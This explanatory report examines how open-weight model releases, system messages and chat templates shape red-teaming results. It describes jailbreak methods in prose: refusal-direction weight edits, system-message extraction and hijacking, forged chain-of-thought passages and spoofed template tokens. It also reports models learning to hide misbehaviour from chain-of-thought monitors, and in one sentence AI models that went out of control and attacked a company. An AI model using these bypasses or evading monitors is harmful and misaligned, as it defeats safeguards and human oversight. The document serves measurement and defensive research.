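# How Developers' Safety Choices for Open-Weight Models Shape What Red-Teamers Find

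## What an open-weight release contains and what a red-teamer can do with it

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters, called weights, anyone can download, run and alter. This report concerns language models, which write text one fragment (a token) at a time. Their weights are numbers, usually billions of them, that determine how the model chooses each token based on the text before it. Well-known open-weight models include Meta's Llama, DeepSeek's R1 and Alibaba's Qwen. In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2 in 2019. An open-weight model is not necessarily open source. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) explains that most developers who publish weights withhold the training code and data, and some attach restrictive licences.

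Red-teaming is the deliberate probing of a model for harmful behaviour or for ways around its safeguards, the measures inside or around the model meant to stop it from giving harmful help. What red-teamers find depends a good deal on decisions the developer made long before they started. If the model is closed, meaning it stays on the developer's own servers, the developer can revisit those decisions after a bad finding. Once the weights are published, the developer can no longer change the copies already released.

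### From training data to download

OpenAI's gpt-oss is a convenient example because the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) covers every stage of the process. The release consists of two models, with roughly 120 billion and 20 billion parameters.

In pretraining, a model learns to predict text by processing a very large collection of it. OpenAI used trillions of tokens, with an emphasis on science, programming and general knowledge. Developers choose what to leave out of this data. OpenAI reused filters from an earlier model, GPT-4o, to remove harmful material, especially hazardous biosecurity knowledge.

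A pretrained model has learned a lot but does not consistently refuse any kind of request. In refusal training, the developer chooses which requests the model should refuse and how well the refusals should hold up when a user tries to get around them. OpenAI used deliberative alignment for this training, a method that teaches a model to reason about written safety rules before it answers.

The model receives a conversation as one long string of tokens, so it also needs a way to tell who is speaking. It relies on a chat template, the fixed layout of special tokens and roles in which it learned to receive messages. OpenAI's template, called harmony, ranks the system message first, followed by the application developer's instructions, the user's messages, the model's own earlier messages and the output of tools. The system message comes before the conversation and sets the model's instructions.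 The model's developer chooses both the layout and a default system message, which in gpt-oss sets how long the model reasons and which tools it may use. OpenAI calls correct use of the format critical to getting the models' best capabilities, so a tester who gets the layout wrong is testing a model that performs somewhat below its best.

Harmony also sorts the model's output into channels, one of which holds the chain of thought, the reasoning text a model produces before its answer. A company that runs a model as a service can hide this text, but anyone who runs the weights can read all of it. The developer's choice with an open release is therefore whether the model reasons in text at all, and whether to train that text to look presentable.

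Finally, OpenAI published the weights under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence with a usage policy. It compressed them so that the larger model fits on a single 80-gigabyte graphics processor and the smaller one runs in 16 gigabytes of memory. The choice of model size also matters for safety, because it affects who can run the model. Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025) estimated in *Beyond Release* that running Meta's Llama 3.1 405B locally takes at least eight high-end processors, at an upfront cost of $200,000 or more. The 20-billion-parameter gpt-oss model needs about as much memory as a good laptop has.

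OpenAI called its document a model card rather than its usual system card, explaining that other people would build the systems. It warned that some downstream users (anyone who runs, adapts or builds on a model after release) would have to add their own safeguards to match the protections on OpenAI's products.

### Three levels of access

Prompt access is the most restricted kind. The tester sends text through a company's chat page or programming interface and reads the output. The company may filter text before and after the model, and it can change the model version without notice. Solaiman and colleagues point out that such hidden additions can skew a tester's view of the model itself. A refusal might come from the weights, from an undisclosed system message, or from a filter that stopped the request before it reached the model.

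The tester runs the model on their own or rented hardware and so has full control of the input. They can write any system message or none, depart from the chat template, write the beginning of the model's answer, and repeat one question ten thousand times. The version stays fixed, so others can repeat the test. The tester can also inspect the weights, which allows automated searches for wording that defeats refusals.

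Access to the weights also lets a tester change the model itself. The tester can fine-tune it (train it further on new data) or edit it so that it largely stops refusing requests. Some companies sell fine-tuning of closed models as a service, but they keep the weights and can watch what customers do. The UK AI Security Institute explains in *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* that trying inputs and reading outputs cannot reveal the risks that come from modification. It therefore recommends audits with full access to the model before an open release.

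The level of access can greatly change a result. In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) tested two attacks on two older Llama chat models, using the same 520 harmful requests. The first attack left the model unchanged and searched automatically for a string of characters to append to each request. It obtained a harmful answer 4.2% of the time from one model and 5.0% from the other, as judged by a human reader. The second attack suppressed the model's internal signal for refusal and succeeded between 66% and 97% of the time, depending on the model and the automated grader. The gap is probably somewhat inflated because the search used less computing power than its inventors did, but the second attack scored far higher with all eight graders.

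Filters, monitoring, account bans and recalls all depend on requests passing through the company's computers. A content filter is a separate program, and someone who has downloaded a model doesn't have to run it. The company also has no record of that person's requests to monitor and no account to close. The UK AI Security Institute still thinks it worthwhile for developers to ship a filter alongside the weights, because although users can disable it trivially, it protects against accidents and unsophisticated misuse, and downstream developers can build it into their products. Bengio and colleagues note that hosting sites can take a model down, which deters casual users, but motivated ones find a copy that somebody has stored or reposted. A business that hosts an open-weight model for its own customers regains all these controls, but only over those customers.

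### Capability and propensity

Suppose a bank instructs the chatbot on its website to discuss only accounts. The chatbot declines when a customer asks for a limerick, but the same weights produce one when run without the bank's instruction. Suppose a second chatbot has the same instruction, but its training data contained no verse. It declines in exactly the same words, so the refusals alone don't show which chatbot could write a limerick without the instruction.

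A model's capability is what it can do without restraints, and its propensity is what it tends to do when asked in a given setting. Data filtering tries to limit capability by keeping the model from learning dangerous material. Refusal training and the system message target propensity and leave most of the model's knowledge intact. Even a high refusal rate is therefore weak evidence about an open-weight model's worst case, because someone who holds the weights can change its propensity and use the capability that remains. The difference in dangerous capability between a model with its safeguards and the same model without them is called its safety gap. For gpt-oss, OpenAI tested refusals and resistance to manipulation separately from dangerous capabilities, and ran some of the capability tests on versions it had fine-tuned to be harmful.

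Compliance is equally weak evidence of what a model can do. In one answer that Wan and colleagues labelled, the model agrees to explain how to make a bomb and then gives a recipe for sauce. The answer shows a propensity to help, but not that the model knows how to build a bomb.

### Attack success rate

Red-teamers usually report an attack success rate, which is the number of successes divided by the number of attempts. The hard part is deciding what counts as a success, and two graders can disagree about the same answers. For example, when the requests are for a false news story, a lenient grader might count every answer that is not a refusal, while a strict one counts only answers that carry out the request and could plausibly do harm.

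| Answers | Lenient grader | Strict grader |
|---|---|---|
| Six refusals | 0 | 0 |
| A believable false story | 1 | 1 |
| An obvious joke, labelled as untrue | 1 | 0 |
| An agreement, then text on another subject | 1 | 0 |
| A general account of how rumours spread | 1 | 0 |
| **Attack success rate** | **4/10 = 40%** | **1/10 = 10%** |

The two graders measure different things, so neither is mistaken, but a reader who sees only "40%" or "10%" cannot tell which one was measured.

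Real graders differ in this way and also make errors. Wan and colleagues gave eight of them the same 1,040 answers from the appended-text attack, half from each Llama model, and the success rates for a single model ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%. All eight agreed on 928 answers, nearly all of them failures, so the whole spread came from the remaining 112. Two graders disagreed about which model was weaker. A classifier from the HarmBench test suite gave rates of 4.4% for Llama 2 and 1.9% for Llama 3, while OpenAI's moderation tool gave 3.5% and 7.7%. The moderation tool's rate for Llama 3 was higher largely because it wrongly flagged refusals, mostly of requests about bombs or other weapons. Raising the pass mark from 3 to 5 on a grader that scores harm from 1 to 5 cut its rate from 4.6% to 1.3%. The human labels came from one annotator, so they are only a reference point. Of the 76 red-teaming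 papers the team reviewed, only five developed their own definition of harm and 23 gave none, which suggests that many published rates rest on a standard nobody chose deliberately.

Grader error does the most damage when true successes are rare. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, give the relation for one try per request:

expected measured rate = (hit rate × true rate) + (false alarm rate × (1 − true rate))

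Suppose an attack works 2% of the time, and the grader catches 90% of real successes but mistakes 5% of failures for successes. The measured success rate is then 0.9 × 0.02 + 0.05 × 0.98, or about 6.7%, and most of the recorded successes are false alarms.

Testers also choose what counts as an attempt. They often try each request many times and count it once if any try works. If a single try succeeds with probability *p*, at least one of *K* tries succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*. At *p* = 1% and *K* = 392, that comes to 98%. Chouldechova and colleagues take the number 392 from a published comparison that reported 89% success for a new attack and 31% for an older one. The new attack had 392 tries at each request, while the older one had a single final answer. In their own experiment, they used no attack and put 160 supposedly harmful requests to a small Llama 2 model 50 times each,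 at a setting that makes its answers more random. 83% of the requests succeeded at least once. Some of those requests were hardly harmful (one asked for tips on using adult dating apps), which also inflates the figure.

The many-tries figure is arguably more relevant for open weights, because someone who downloads a model can keep querying it for as long as they pay for electricity, without the query limits a hosted service can impose.

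### The case for and against publishing weights

The fullest recent statement in favour of open weights is an open letter of July 24, 2026, on Microsoft's page *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). Its signatories argue that outside researchers can examine open models, find weaknesses and develop safeguards, whereas closed models may fail in ways outsiders cannot detect. They also argue that defenders against cyberattacks need models comparable to the attackers', and they want startups, universities and public institutions to be able to build on advanced models without training their own. Bengio and colleagues list similar benefits, including being able to adapt models to minority languages and keep sensitive data on one's own machines.

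The signatories have interests of their own. Shepard (2026) notes in Fortune that wider adoption of open-weight models could increase chip sales for firms like Nvidia, which signed. Constantin (2026), in *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't*, counted 25 signatories on the first day; OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were not among them. By August 3 there were more than 270, and Microsoft's list now includes OpenAI and Google but not Anthropic.

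An incident earlier that July supports the defensive argument. OpenAI models that had gone out of control launched a cyberattack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models for download. Its head of machine learning, Yacine Jernite, told CNBC that the company first tried to analyse the attack with Anthropic's Fable 5, but the model's guardrails could not identify the work as defensive. Hugging Face then turned to GLM 5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and contained the attack "very quickly", according to the CNBC report that Formosa Deportiva republished as *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta warn against premature restrictions of open-weight models*. This account comes from a single company whose business is open models, but it does show that refusals can hinder defenders. It also shows why people worry about open-weight models, since an attacker can download the same one.

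The two sides agree about the risks more than one might expect. The signatories accept that released weights are beyond the developer's control and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. Bengio and colleagues add that use is largely unmonitored, that products built on a model inherit its flaws, and that attackers can study open models to find weaknesses in similar closed ones. These points weaken the signatories' comparison with open-source software, where public scrutiny leads to repairs. Users of vulnerable software generally want those repairs, but someone misusing a model wants to keep the unrepaired version, and nobody can take it away.

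The disagreement is about how much harm a given release adds. Bengio and colleagues describe one way to judge this, called marginal risk, which is the risk a release adds to what existing models and other technologies already make possible. They warn that small increases in risk, each acceptable alone, can add up to a large one. They also say that the benefits of releasing models too weak to be dangerous may outweigh the added risk, depending on how much risk decision-makers will tolerate. Fewer models will be that weak as open-weight models improve. In February 2026 they put the best open-weight models less than a year behind the best closed ones, and by July Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was beating leading American models on some benchmarks.

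## System messages: shipped, removed or undisclosed

A developer can change how often a model refuses by editing the system message, without changing the weights. This takes almost no effort, but anyone who controls the model's input can reverse it just as easily. Two people who test the same weights with different system messages can therefore get very different results, even if neither makes a mistake.

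### How the message reaches the model

A business writes its system message once, and its software adds the text to every conversation, so a customer sees only their own question and the model's answer.

The chat template joins the message and the question into the string that the model reads, and from the whole string the model calculates how probable each possible next token is:

probability of the next token = f(weights, system message + user's message + answer so far)

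The software picks a token, adds it to the string and repeats the calculation. The weights are the same in every conversation, but the system message is part of the string, so it can affect every token of the answer.

Whether a chat model refuses depends mostly on the first few tokens of its response. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) observed that a chat model tends to open its refusals with one of a few stock phrases ("I cannot" for Llama 2), so they could estimate the chance of a refusal from the probability of that opening alone. A system message that warns against harmful content can make the opening more probable, and after "I cannot" the most likely continuation is usually a refusal.

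No separate program checks that the answer obeys the system message. A model follows the message only as far as it has been trained to, and some models follow it much more closely than others.

A tester who omits the system message may still be testing with one, because some chat templates add a default. In the Llama 3.1 discussion *new tokenizer contains the cutoff date and today date by default*, yuchenlin pointed out that an updated template had begun to insert a message with two dates, and another user complained of "massive headaches". By contrast, when a prompt includes an image, the template for the Llama 3.2 vision model includes a system message only if the user supplies one, according to pcuenq in *Update chat template*. The safest course is to print the assembled prompt and read it.

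### What a test shows about a product

Suppose a red-teamer downloads a model, sends it 100 harmful requests with no system message, and gets 20 harmful answers. A product built on the model might give a different number, depending on its system message.

Some developers ship no safety message, so refusals come from training alone. OpenAI comes close to this with gpt-oss, which it trained to follow its safety policies by default. When a developer ships no message, the 20% rate applies to anyone who runs the model as delivered, including a business that adds nothing of its own. If a business writes its own message or runs a filter, its product's rate could be lower or higher, since a message can encourage compliance as well as caution.

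A developer may also run the model in its own app with an unpublished system message. If the red-teamer finds a rate of 3% in the app, the hidden message is only one possible reason, as with any hosted model. Neither the app's 3% nor the downloaded model's 20% shows how safe the other is. In its warning about the extra protections on its own products, OpenAI doesn't specify whether they include a hidden message. To find out which safeguard lowered the rate, an outsider has to ask the developer.

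Downstream users can replace the system message that a developer shipped. In *Further update with slight improvements to the prompt template*, clayp proposed replacing Meta's message with a blank slot in a repackaged copy of Llama 2. If a product's owner filled that slot with a different message, a test run with Meta's message would not describe the product. Likewise, a test of the product may reveal little about the developer's training, because the owner's message may have caused a harmful answer or prevented one. Meta's paper *Llama 2* (2023) advises developers to run safety tests for their own application before they deploy the chat models, because Meta had tested only in English and could not cover every scenario.

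### Llama 2's strict default

Meta released the Llama 2 chat models in July 2023 with a default system message of about eighty words. Its instructions were to be helpful, respectful and honest, and to avoid harmful, unethical, toxic or illegal content in answers. They also included explaining what was wrong with a nonsensical question and not sharing false information.

Users soon complained of false refusals, in which the model refused requests it should have answered. Within about a month, Meta recommended that the system message no longer be the default, citing overly broad instructions to be cautious as one cause of false refusals. It kept the text as an example for anyone who wanted to experiment with it. *how to prompt llama*, a guide from the hosting company Replicate dated 14 August 2023, had a section headed "Get rid of the default system prompt". The weights had not changed, but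 anyone who followed Meta's new advice was running a less restricted model than someone who had followed the original instructions.

Meta had reported a false refusal rate of about 0.05% on its helpfulness data. In *llama we doing this again*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, one writer did not believe the rate at all, and another replied that Meta had claimed it only for that dataset. The reply seems fair, because a model can answer nearly every everyday request and still refuse many harmless requests that sound harmful.

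In *JailbreakBench*, Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues (2024) tested harmless requests of that kind, pairing each of 100 harmful requests with a benign one on the same topic. For example, they paired a request for a fake charity's business plan with a question about businesses that have illegally used charitable donations. Llama 2 refused more than 60% of the benign requests, while Vicuna, a chat model that outside researchers built on Llama, refused 9%. Chao and colleagues concede that some of the benign requests are borderline.

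JailbreakBench tested Llama 2 with Meta's strict system message, months after Meta had stopped recommending it as the default, and its rules do not let attackers change the message. On the harmful requests, three of the four attacks tested succeeded 0% to 3% of the time against Llama 2 and 69% to 90% against Vicuna. The fourth, which combined a hand-built prompt with an automated search for text to append, succeeded 90% of the time against Llama 2 despite the message. JailbreakBench did not test Llama 2 without the message, so its results cannot separate the message's effect from that of refusal training. Readers who assume these figures describe Llama 2 as Meta then recommended running it will probably expect too many refusals and too few successful attacks.

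### Varying the message in an experiment

An anonymous conference submission, *Is the System Message Really Important for Jailbreaks in Large Language Models?* (2024), tested each of seven models with a short system message, a long one or none. The models were GPT-3.5, two Llama 2 chat models, two Llama 2 base models without refusal training, and two versions of Vicuna. The short message was the first sentence of Llama 2's default, which describes a helpful, respectful and honest assistant. The long message was nearly all the rest of the default, including the warnings about harmful content.

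For each model and setting, the researchers used a program that rewrites known attack prompts to produce 300 prompts that worked. They then tried those prompts on the same model in the other two settings, and an automated classifier judged the answers.

The text of the submission says the same prompts succeeded against the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model 7% of the time with the long system message and 100% with none, but the 100% is not a measurement. The program had developed those prompts against the model with no message, so they worked there by construction, and the results table has a dash instead of a figure for that setting. When the researchers tried the prompts in a close variant of the no-message setting, they succeeded only 46% of the time.

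A fairer comparison uses the prompts developed against the short message, which were new to both other settings. On the same model, they succeeded 13.7% of the time with the long message and 57.7% with no message. With 300 prompts, chance would shift either rate by about six percentage points at most. The true uncertainty is somewhat larger because the prompts come from only 77 templates and resemble one another, but a 44-point gap is too large to be due to chance.

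In 13 of the 14 comparisons the table allows, the same prompts succeeded less often against a model with the long message than against that model with a different setting. The exception was the larger Vicuna, on which the prompts succeeded about 97% of the time with the long message and 96% with no message.

The short message, by contrast, had mixed results. On the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model, prompts developed against the long message succeeded 97.0% of the time with the short message and 67.7% with no message. Across all seven models, the short message did better than no message on three, worse on three and the same on one. Perhaps asking for a helpful assistant without mentioning harm makes some models more compliant, though the experiment was not designed to test this. Readers learn very little from a report that a model "had a system message".

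The researchers also searched automatically for better system messages. They began with variants of the long one, had a language model rephrase and combine them, and kept the versions that let the fewest attacks through. With the best message found for each model, 3 of 700 prompts succeeded against the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model and none succeeded against the 13-billion-parameter one, but 41% still succeeded against the larger Vicuna. The researchers suggest that companies could hide such messages in their services.

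These results probably overstate how well the messages work. The researchers picked the best messages by their scores on the same 700 prompts, and they didn't rewrite the attacks to get around the new messages, as a real attacker would. The search also scored each message only on how many attacks it blocked, so a message that made the model refuse every request would have got a perfect score.

### When someone has altered the weights

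A system message can sometimes restore some of the refusals an attacker has removed. Arditi and colleagues edited the weights of several chat models so that the models largely stopped refusing. They then put 159 harmful requests to each edited model, once with the developer's default system message and once with none. For Llama 2 they used the strict message, while Qwen's default only instructed the model to be a helpful assistant.

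| Edited model | Attack success rate with default message | Attack success rate with no message |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 22.6% | 79.9% |
| Llama 2 13B | 6.9% | 61.0% |
| Llama 2 70B | 4.4% | 62.9% |
| Qwen 7B | 79.2% | 74.8% |
| Qwen 14B | 84.3% | 74.8% |
| Qwen 72B | 78.0% | 79.2% |

After its weights were edited, the largest Llama 2 model gave 7 harmful answers with the default system message and 100 without it. A tester who left the message in place would have concluded that the edit barely worked. An attacker who had edited the weights would be unlikely to keep the message, so the figure without it is a better guide to what that attacker could do. Arditi and colleagues make the same point, but report both figures because the standard test procedure requires the default message.

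Llama 2's system message contains safety rules and Qwen's does not, but this seems to explain little of the difference between the two families. Arditi and colleagues had expected it to explain the difference, so they gave the edited Qwen models Llama 2's message. The success rate fell only from 79.2% to 75.5% on the 7-billion-parameter model (six answers) and from 84.3% to 78.0% on the 14-billion-parameter one (ten answers).

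Arditi and colleagues then tried 12 settings of the system message, including an empty one, on the smallest Llama 2 and on Qwen 7B. Llama 2's success rate varied greatly with the setting, averaging 30.0% with a standard deviation of 23.3 points. Qwen's averaged 76.7%, with a standard deviation of 5.9 points. Meta's training seems to have made Llama 2 unusually responsive to system messages, though Arditi and colleagues leave the cause open.

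Vicuna's results in the earlier experiment fit this pattern, since its success rates stayed high whatever the message. Both experiments used models from 2023, and their exact figures should not be applied to newer ones. Two model families from that period responded so differently to the same eighty-word message that a tester has to measure the effect separately for each model.

### Order of authority in gpt-oss

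A protective system message is of little use if a user can cancel it with a contrary instruction. OpenAI tried to prevent this in gpt-oss by training the models on examples of conflicting messages from different roles, so that they would follow harmony's order of authority (system message, then application developer, then user).

The order is meant for cases where one company hosts gpt-oss and its customers build apps on it. The host may let these app builders attach their own developer message to every request from their users. OpenAI recognised that an app builder could use this message to bypass the model's safeguards. If the model follows the order, the host can set limits in the system message that the app builder cannot override, and the app builder can set limits for the users.

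OpenAI tested whether the two gpt-oss models follow the order and compared them with o4-mini, one of its closed models. In the extraction test, a user tries to make the model reveal its system message. In the hijacking test, the system message forbids the model to say "access granted" unless a secret condition is met, and a user tries to make it say the words anyway. In the remaining tests, a user tries to trick the model into revealing a forbidden phrase or a password. A score of 1 means the model passed every time.

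| Test | gpt-oss-120b | gpt-oss-20b | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction of the system message | 0.832 | 0.881 | 0.993 |
| Hijacking | 0.780 | 0.639 | 0.917 |
| Phrase, protected by system message | 0.912 | 0.793 | 0.937 |
| Password, protected by system message | 0.965 | 0.947 | 0.982 |
| Phrase, protected by developer message | 0.909 | 0.661 | 0.912 |
| Password, protected by developer message | 1.000 | 0.946 | 0.947 |

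The gpt-oss models did worse than o4-mini on almost every test, with one clear exception: the larger model's perfect score on the last test. Users' hijacking attempts succeeded 36% of the time against the smaller model and 22% against the larger, compared with 8% against o4-mini. The larger gpt-oss model revealed its system message in about 17% of extraction tests, and o4-mini in fewer than 1%, a difference that matters to any business that wants to keep its message secret.

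OpenAI also tested known jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get round refusals, and the gpt-oss models resisted them about as well as o4-mini. OpenAI inferred from the two sets of results that developers may be less able to stop jailbreaks with a system message on gpt-oss than OpenAI is on o4-mini. The reasoning is that training has made the gpt-oss models fairly good at refusing by themselves, but a system message can add less protection if users can override it more easily.

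This inference is reasonable but indirect, because saying "access granted" is harmless in itself, and a model might drop an arbitrary rule about a phrase more readily than a rule against helping with a crime. A direct test would send gpt-oss the same jailbreaks with and without a protective message, as the 2024 experiment did for older models. OpenAI points out that developers can also fine-tune gpt-oss to resist the jailbreaks they encounter. That takes more work than writing a message, but a user can't override it by citing a higher authority.

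### False refusals, and who pays for them

A bank that runs a chatbot on its own servers can choose a cautious system message and accept that the chatbot will refuse some harmless questions, which will lose the bank some goodwill. The message gives the bank some protection because customers can write only the user's part of the input, so they have to get around the message without removing it. If too many customers complain, the bank can loosen the wording the same afternoon.

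The trade-off is worse when a developer ships the same message with open weights. Honest users who keep the default get the false refusals, while someone intent on misuse can delete it. A strict default may still stop careless or casual misuse, which is also the UK AI Security Institute's reason for shipping a filter that users can switch off. Whether that justifies the false refusals depends on how many casual misusers keep the default, which none of these experiments measured.

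Meta's documentation for Llama 4, released in 2025, offers a system message template that developers can adapt, reproduced on a page called *Suggested System Prompt*. The documentation recommends a good system message as a way to reduce false refusals and "preachy" language. The suggested message discourages excessive caution, whereas the one Meta shipped two years earlier asked for caution.

Training a model to obey its system message over the user's text does not help against a person who runs the weights. In a hosted product, the host writes the system message. A person running the model privately writes both, so they can put a request to ignore safety rules in the system message, where the model gives it priority. Refusal training may still lead the model to decline, but the input no longer contains a developer instruction to support the refusal.

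## Exposed reasoning and the public red-teaming of gpt-oss-20b

OpenAI trained gpt-oss to refuse harmful requests but chose not to directly train its chain of thought to look safe.

The decision was meant to keep the reasoning useful for monitoring. A company that runs a reasoning model can use a second program to read the chain of thought and flag signs of misbehaviour, such as a plan to fake a test result. OpenAI's earlier research found that this helps, but that a model penalised for "bad thoughts" can learn to leave them out of its reasoning and misbehave anyway, without the monitor detecting it.

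gpt-oss's reasoning can contain invented claims and language that breaks OpenAI's safety policies, so OpenAI tells developers to filter or summarise it before showing it to users. This is sensible advice for a company with a chatbot, but it doesn't stop people who run the model at home from seeing the unfiltered reasoning.

### Whether the grader reads the reasoning

Suppose a user asks for a threatening letter to a neighbour. The model drafts two sentences of the letter in its reasoning, then classifies the request as a policy violation and refuses in its final answer. A grader that reads only the final answer records a refusal and misses the two sentences in the reasoning.

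If 3 of 100 requests get a harmful final answer and another 7 get a refusal after a harmful draft in the reasoning, a grader that reads only final answers reports 3%, while one that also reads the reasoning reports 10%. The lower figure is appropriate for a product that hides the reasoning, but not for a downloaded copy, where the user can read the harmful drafts too. Grading the reasoning also adds a source of error, because a model often restates a harmful request before refusing it, and an automated grader may mistake the restatement for help.

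In *Strong but Brittle*, Chen, Han and colleagues (2025) graded only final answers, which they considered the practical risk. Their rates therefore exclude harmful content that appeared only in the reasoning. OpenAI describes its refusal scores as checks for unsafe "output", which could refer to the reasoning or the final answer.

### The Kaggle challenge

On August 5, 2025, the day it released gpt-oss, OpenAI opened a public red-teaming contest for the smaller model, gpt-oss-20b, on Kaggle, a website that hosts data science competitions. Infosecurity Magazine reported a prize fund of $500,000. The contest page, *Red-Teaming Challenge* by Sculley, Marks and Howard (2025), listed ten prizes of $50,000 each.

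Teams had three weeks to submit up to five previously unreported findings. Each finding needed a structured file with the prompts and outputs so that others could reproduce it. Each team also had to submit a write-up explaining its strategy, tools and threat analysis, and could include code that reran the tests automatically. Teams could use any method that did not retrain the model or alter its weights, so the contest did not cover what an attacker could do by fine-tuning. Three of the seven judges worked at OpenAI. The others included researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation.

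The contest drew far fewer submissions than sign-ups. MCML's *Top 20 in OpenAI's Red-Teaming Challenge* (2025), an announcement by the Munich Center for Machine Learning, reports more than 5,900 participants and more than 600 submissions. Durner also reports more than 600 submissions in *Safety evaluation competition on OpenAI gpt-oss concluded*. A saved copy of the contest page lists 5,555 entrants and only 207 submissions, probably because someone saved it before the late submissions came in.

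### What a contest for new findings leaves out

The judges scored each finding from 0 to 10 on severity of harm, breadth of harm, novelty, reproducibility and methodological insight. A duplicate of a known vulnerability got 0 for novelty, and a finding that opened up a new class of vulnerability got 10. If two teams found the same thing, the judges considered when each team had saved its files in deciding priority.

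These rules make sense for a developer that already knows the common failures and wants to hear about others. They also discourage contestants from reporting failures that ordinary users run into every day, because somebody has probably reported them already. The breadth score doesn't correct for this, since it measures how many people a failure could harm, not how often the model fails.

Holistic AI, a company that sells AI governance software, won a prize for testing gpt-oss-20b both alone and as an agent, a program in which the model uses tools to carry out a task. Its paper, *Mind the Gap* (2025), started with 50 randomly chosen harmful objectives and kept the 38 that the model rejected when asked directly. This was a reasonable way to study attacks, but it excluded the 12 objectives (24%) that the model had not rejected. The model may not have given dangerous help with those 12, and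 the researchers had set it to its lowest level of reasoning. Still, someone deciding whether to put the model in a product might be more interested in the excluded objectives than in the ones the paper kept.

The number of findings can't be turned into a failure rate because the rules did not require contestants to count failed attempts. If contestants submitted 1,500 valid findings, they might have needed 20,000 attempts or 20 million. The cap of five findings per team and the penalty for duplicates also distort the count. A second model that produced half as many findings in a similar contest might be safer, or it might have attracted fewer contestants.

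### How much instructions matter

Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, tested how much the wording of red-teaming instructions can change the results. They took instructions from five real exercises for human testers and had a language model rewrite each one for three kinds of harm (to autonomy, the body and mental health) at three levels of detail, which gave 45 sets of instructions. A single attacking model wrote 100 prompts from each set and refined them automatically against five open-weight models. Another language model judged the answers. Of the 22,500 attacks, 20,812 produced a usable result.

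The kind of harm and the level of detail are the best-tested factors, because the researchers varied them deliberately. Attacks succeeded 18.3% of the time when the instruction named only a broad kind of harm, 16.1% when it named a narrower kind, and 17.3% when it also gave a specific example of the narrower kind. The differences were larger within particular kinds of harm. Against GLM-5.2, the largest target, attacks written from a general instruction about physical harm succeeded 13.9% of the time, compared with 5.3% when the instruction named a particular poison. The researchers estimate that a typical change in the kind of harm shifted the odds of success by a factor of about 1.24, and a typical change of target model by about 1.31.

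The evidence on other features of the instructions is weaker. Attacks succeeded 21.7% of the time when the instructions included examples and 14.4% when they didn't, but whether a set of instructions had examples depended entirely on which of the five original exercises it came from. Because those exercises also differed in many other ways, five are too few to isolate the effect of examples, even with thousands of attacks. The same problem affects the finding that attacks succeeded less often when the instructions included definitions of harm (15.1% against 18.7%).

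Feffer and colleagues conclude that a success rate can't be interpreted if it is reported without its instructions. That seems too strong for differences of a few percentage points, though it is a good reason to publish the instructions. Their experiment makes it more likely that the Kaggle contest's list of suggested topics, which included deception, sabotage and hidden motives, affected what contestants looked for and therefore found. The experiment had no human testers or prizes, so it doesn't measure how the contest's rules affected contestants.

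### Imitating the model's own reasoning

The best-explained finding from the contest concerns text that sounds like the model's reasoning. Charles Ye and Jasmine Cui presented it at the closing workshop and later developed it with Hadfield-Menell in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (2026). To each of 313 harmful requests, they added an invented passage that imitated the model's chain of thought and concluded that the request was allowed. They sent each request and its passage in an ordinary user message, so the chat template correctly marked both as the user's text.

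Both gpt-oss models gave harmful answers more than 80% of the time. The rate was 0% to 4% for the plain requests and standard jailbreaks, although the jailbreak figures came from OpenAI's own reports and are not directly comparable.

The argument in the invented passage made little difference to the success rate. Absurd reasons, such as the colour of the user's shirt, worked 60% of the time and plausible ones 63%. When another model reworded the passages to keep the argument but remove the style, the success rate fell from 61% to 10%.

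To find out why, they trained a simple classifier on the model's internal activations. They put the same web text inside the markers for each role (user, reasoning, tool output and so on), so the classifier could learn only how the markers changed the activations. They then ran it on the attacks. On average, it gave the forged passages a 79% probability of being reasoning, even though they were in a user message, and gave the model's real reasoning only 68%. Attacks in the group with the lowest probabilities succeeded 9% of the time, and those in the group with the highest succeeded 90% of the time. Part of that gap arises because the comparison mixed the original passages with the reworded ones, which were already known to fail more often. The results still support the explanation that the model recognises its own reasoning largely by its style.

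Publishing the reasoning probably makes these forgeries easier, since anyone can collect samples of the style. But the same method also succeeded between 17% and 52% of the time against OpenAI's closed GPT-5 models, so hiding the reasoning would not be enough to stop the forgeries.

After about 15 hours of testing, Roe, Sanderson and colleagues, a security team at the University of Chicago, judged gpt-oss-20b "exceptionally robust" to jailbreaks that rely on prompts alone. They also noticed that the model sometimes invented a new policy when it complied with a harmful request. Their verdict was reasonable for the attacks they tried, but 15 hours was too short to establish how the model would respond to others.

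### Dependence on the chat template

The chat template marks where gpt-oss's reasoning ends and its answer begins. Chen and colleagues, whose contest entry finished in the top 20, found that an attacker could imitate this switch and make the model answer as though it had already checked the request. They tried several such attacks on five sets of harmful requests, and the strongest succeeded more than 90% of the time on most sets. These rates average four graders, one of which checks only for refusal phrases, so some fairly harmless answers count towards them. One attack on gpt-oss-20b had a success rate of 86% but an average harm score of about 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1.

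An obvious defence is to remove the template's special tokens from user input. This cut the simplest attack's success rate almost to zero, but a version written without special tokens succeeded 38% to 50% of the time, depending on the defence. Another attack, which replaced the model's own reasoning with a detailed plan, still succeeded 85% of the time after the tokens were removed. The model seems to have learned a general tendency to answer once something like reasoning has appeared.

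### Rates from one detailed study

In *Quant Fever, Reasoning Blackholes, Schrodinger's Compliance, and More*, Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025) compared several attacks on gpt-oss-20b with baselines. They graded answers with StrongREJECT, a published scoring method, using GPT-4o mini as the judge. The last row of the table counts cases of endless repetition, which can be identified without judging harm.

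| Test | Baseline | Result | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat template removed | 0% with no attack | 6.7% | Raw input |
| Template removed and reasoning supplied | 0% with no attack | 23.3% | Raw input |
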